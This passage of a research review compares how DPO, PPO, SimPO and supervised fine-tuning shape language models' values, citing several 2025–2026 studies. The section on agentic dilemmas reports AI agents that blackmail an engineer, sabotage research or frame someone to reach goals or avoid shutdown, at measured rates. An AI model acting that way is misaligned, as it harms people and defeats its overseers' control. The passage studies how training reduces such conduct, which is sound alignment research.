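| Climate action, support | Support chosen | +0.05 | +0.44 | +0.24 |
| Climate action, opposition | Opposition chosen | +0.04 | +0.57 | +0.02 |

The explanation fits the DPO results well. Training on common preference pairs barely changed the model's support for climate action, while training on pairs with a built-in value gap raised it by 0.44. A single model wrote both responses in each of these pairs, so they differed far more consistently in stance than in style, and the DPO-trained model learned the stance. This is good evidence that DPO can teach more than style.

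The explanation fits the other two methods less well. SimPO's shift of 0.27 on climate with common pairs is not minimal, and the value gap didn't increase it. PPO moved more with common pairs than with supportive ones on all three topics. Perhaps the common pairs reward answering over refusing. A model that had learned from WildChat to refuse would then become more supportive just by answering.

The results also don't rank the methods reliably. Bhatia and colleagues attribute the differences to the form of each loss, but they trained DPO with a learning rate 20 times higher than that of PPO or SimPO. They also conclude that DPO shifts a model only partway towards stances that its SFT made unlikely. That describes immigration, but on abortion and climate the shift towards opposition was larger than the shift towards support. After SFT on Alpaca, moreover, PPO moved models towards opposition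 more than DPO did on eight of the 11 topics. (The published drifts for Llama and Qwen after Alpaca are identical, so at least one of the two sets must be wrong.)

Some evidence at a much larger scale supports the importance of SFT. In an informal update, Google DeepMind's interpretability team compared the production versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash with versions that had gone through only pre-training and SFT. The two versions of each model scored very similarly on tests of ethical dilemmas, unsafe answers, unnecessary refusals and cheating on programming tasks. The team warns against assuming the same of other model families or of future Gemini models.

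*Value Drifts* measures stances only in written answers on the same topics as the synthetic training pairs. It shows that a model can acquire an opinion from either method, but not whether that opinion would affect what the model does.

### Choices between conflicting values

Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, tested choices instead of opinions. They took 66 values from Anthropic's constitution for Claude. One of these, admitting mistakes honestly and taking proportionate responsibility without apologising over and over, closely matches the expenses example. They trained Olmo 3 and Qwen3 models on one value at a time and measured how each model's adherence to the other values changed.

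For DPO, the researchers searched six public preference datasets for pairs in which a judge model rated one response as clearly more faithful to a given value. This yielded 4,000 pairs for each of 49 values. Before DPO, they trained every model by SFT on data from which they had removed anything relevant to the 66 values. For comparison, they also trained the base models by SFT on 5,000 synthetic examples of a single value.

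The test consisted of 11,188 scenarios in which two values recommend different actions. A judge model scored how far the trained model's action followed each value. If $a$ is a model's average score for a value before training and $a'$ is its score afterwards, the effect of training is

$$G = \frac{a' - a}{1 - a} \quad \text{if } a' \ge a, \qquad G = \frac{a' - a}{a} \quad \text{otherwise}$$

A rise from 0.2 to 0.6, for example, gives 0.4 / 0.8 = 0.5, so training closed half of the remaining gap. A fall from 0.2 to 0.1 gives −0.5.

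With both methods, training on a value consistently made models favour it. Following one value in these scenarios means going against another, so the result shows a modest trade-off as well as a change in style. However, the actions were single replies, not steps with real tools. The study also can't show which method instils a value better, because the DPO and SFT data came from different sources and the two methods started from different models.

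Training on one value also changed others, and the researchers tried to predict these side effects. Similarity between the values' written descriptions was almost useless, with a rank correlation of 0.05, so a developer who trains for candour can't tell from the wording of a rubric what else will change. Similarity between persona vectors was among the best predictors, with a correlation of about 0.45. A persona vector is a direction of the kind used in activation steering, computed from responses that follow a value and responses that violate it. Any such similarity measure could have reached at most about 0.89, so the vectors capture a real pattern but leave much unexplained. As an earlier example of side effects, Liu and colleagues cite work in which training models to be warmer also made them more sycophantic and less accurate.

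A further experiment tested whether models return to their trained values after a reply that violates them. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B with DPO on 64 sets of six values each. They then inserted a violating reply as if the model had written it, followed by a user message asking the model to continue. Models were more likely to return to their values if the six persona vectors in their set were similar to one another (a rank correlation of 0.43). Similarity between the descriptions of the values made no significant difference. Candour may therefore hold up better when the developer trains it alongside values that have similar effects inside the model, though this experiment covered only one model.

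Bhatia and colleagues found little difference in stance within the pairs of UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF. Yet Liu and colleagues judged that 93% of the pairs they sampled from UltraFeedback, and 86% of those from HH-RLHF, differed clearly in at least one of the 66 values. These findings are compatible because a pair needs to differ in only one value to count, and some of the values, such as avoiding padding or a preachy tone, concern style rather than stance. The paired responses in a dataset can differ widely in one value and not at all in another, so a developer has to measure the difference for the trait in question.

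### Does DPO only add a steering vector?

Raina, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025), in *D-STEER*, argue that DPO teaches models "how to behave, not what to believe". Their argument begins with one-token responses, the case that Razin and colleagues also analysed. The logit of each token is the inner product of its output vector $e$ with the hidden state $h$, the list of numbers that the model's last layer produces. With $e_+$ for the chosen token's vector and $e_-$ for the rejected token's,

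$$\log \pi(y^+ \mid x) - \log \pi(y^- \mid x) = h \cdot (e_+ - e_-)$$

Training with DPO therefore pushes the hidden state in the direction $e_+ - e_-$. The researchers argue that if this direction is similar for most pairs, DPO will in effect add roughly the same steering vector to the hidden state whatever the prompt.

Raina and colleagues tested this on Llama-2-7B, which they trained with DPO on two public datasets. They measured how training had changed the final hidden state for each of a set of new prompts, then averaged these changes to get one vector, $v^*$. The individual changes mostly pointed the same way as the average, with cosine similarities between 0.92 and 0.96 (1 means the same direction). Adding a vector of this kind to the untrained model's hidden states made its outputs resemble those of the trained model. Subtracting $v^*$ from the trained model's hidden states nearly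 restored the original behaviour. They conclude that DPO leaves the model's concepts and beliefs almost untouched.

The reversal adds little evidence beyond the cosine similarities. A model's output depends only on its final hidden state, so subtracting the exact change that training made to that state must restore the original output, however deep the change was. If the changes are similar for all prompts, subtracting their average will nearly restore it too.

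A trait that can be reversed is not necessarily shallow. Suppose a model admits its errors in every style and in unfamiliar tasks, even when doing so makes it miss a deadline. By the functional definition, it would have a preference for candour, even if a researcher could remove that preference by subtracting a vector. In the study by Liu and colleagues, persona vectors helped predict choices between conflicting values, which suggests that a single direction can represent more than wording.

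A developer can test for a uniform shift. Adding the same vector to the final hidden state changes each token's logit by a fixed amount, regardless of the prompt. Suppose the assistant's first word decides whether it admits an error or defends its total, and the shift multiplies the odds of an admission by 4. An assistant that used to admit real errors 20% of the time would now do so 50% of the time, but it would also "admit" an error in 17% of correct totals, up from 5%. A model that had learned candour would admit more real errors without admitting more errors it hadn't made.

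The evidence doesn't show that DPO is so limited. Raina and colleagues' formula allows the size of the shift to vary with the prompt, so it could be large for real errors and close to zero for unfounded complaints. A cosine similarity of 0.94 also leaves 12% of the change's squared length (1 − 0.94²) outside the shared direction, and that part might include whatever the model learned about particular situations. And the starting model seems to have had only pre-training, so much of the shared shift could be the change from continuing text to answering as an assistant.

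The researchers trained no model with SFT for comparison. The same calculation applied to the SFT loss gives a very similar result. With $w$ for the weight that DPO puts on a pair and $\pi_k$ for the probability of token $k$, the gradients are

$$\nabla_h \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta w\,(e_+ - e_-), \qquad \nabla_h \mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\Big(e_+ - \sum_k \pi_k e_k\Big)$$

DPO and SFT both push the hidden state towards the chosen token's vector, but DPO pushes it away from the rejected token's vector and SFT pushes it away from the average vector over all tokens. If the form of the gradient made DPO shallow, it would make SFT shallow too. Experiments also provide evidence of vector-like effects beyond DPO. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compared models before and after training on a single subject. Adding the difference in activations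 to a model made it write text similar to the training data, even though the researchers had measured that difference on the first few tokens of random text.

The steering-vector argument is therefore a reason to test how a trained model responds to different situations, not a reason to prefer SFT to DPO. Experiments on activations can't replace tests of behaviour.

### From giving advice to taking action

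Supervised training provides the best evidence on whether a model acts on a preference, even when that means giving something up, and in situations unlike its training. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, studied fictional dilemmas in which an AI agent can reach its goal, or avoid being shut down, by doing something unethical, such as blackmailing an engineer, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. Behaving well in these tests means giving up the goal, so a polite or principled tone isn't enough to pass.

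Claude Sonnet 4 chose the unethical action in 22% of runs. The researchers first tried filtered SFT. They generated about 10,000 transcripts of similar dilemmas and used a judge model to keep only those in which the assistant behaved well. They then changed how they generated the data:

| SFT data | Size in tokens | Unethical actions |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, filtered for good behaviour | 30 million | 15% |
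| Similar dilemmas, with ethical reasoning in the responses | about 30 million | 3% |
| The same, with more examples | 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to users facing dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The examples in the second and third rows all show an assistant making the right choice in a situation much like the test, but the results differ greatly. To get the better responses, the researchers added an instruction to the prompt, such as to be transparent and respect established rules, and removed it before training. These responses more often explained the choice in terms of values. The original responses had been filtered only on the final choice, so they gave little indication of why it was right, and many simply ignored the unethical option.

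The advice data in the last row resemble the test least. A user describes their own dilemma, and the assistant gives a considered answer in an ordinary chat, without tools. Training on these data still changed what the model did as an agent, which is stronger evidence of a general disposition than success after training on similar dilemmas. The model trained on advice also did best on a separate, broader assessment of misaligned behaviour. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had been trained on dilemmas like those in the test. Its blackmail rate was near zero, but it misbehaved more often in other situations than Claude Opus 4.5, a later model, so the low rate reflected a narrow change.

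Kutasov and colleagues think the advice works because it teaches ethical reasoning, but the experiment doesn't fully isolate that cause. In the last step of preparing the data, Claude rewrote each response to fit the relevant part of its constitution. Without that step, the rate of unethical actions was 19%. The rewriting may have improved the reasoning, the values or the general quality of the responses, and it probably improved all three.

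They also found signs that a trait can depend on the character the model is playing. Sonnet 4 sabotaged research more often when the prompt gave the AI a name other than Claude, although the name should make no difference. In other experiments, models answered differently when asked what they thought than when asked what Claude thought. A developer could run the same check on the expenses assistant by changing only its name.

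The study shows that how broadly a model generalises from SFT depends heavily on the examples. It has no DPO arm, so it doesn't show that SFT generalises better than DPO. The researchers report similar effects from reinforcement learning on the same prompts with suitable rewards, which suggests that the finding isn't specific to SFT. In a related study, Google DeepMind researchers trained Gemini 3 Flash first on documents stating that Gemini has certain traits and then on chats demonstrating them. They report that the chat training instilled traits that generalised beyond the training distribution.

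What a model learns from such examples also depends on its earlier training. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about their intended values, then gave them identical fine-tuning. The models could end up with different values depending on the documents. Similarly, the same conversations in which an assistant admits its errors might teach one model to be honest and another to defer to users. Both models would respond in much the same way to a justified complaint, but they would differ when the user was wrong or when nobody had noticed an error.
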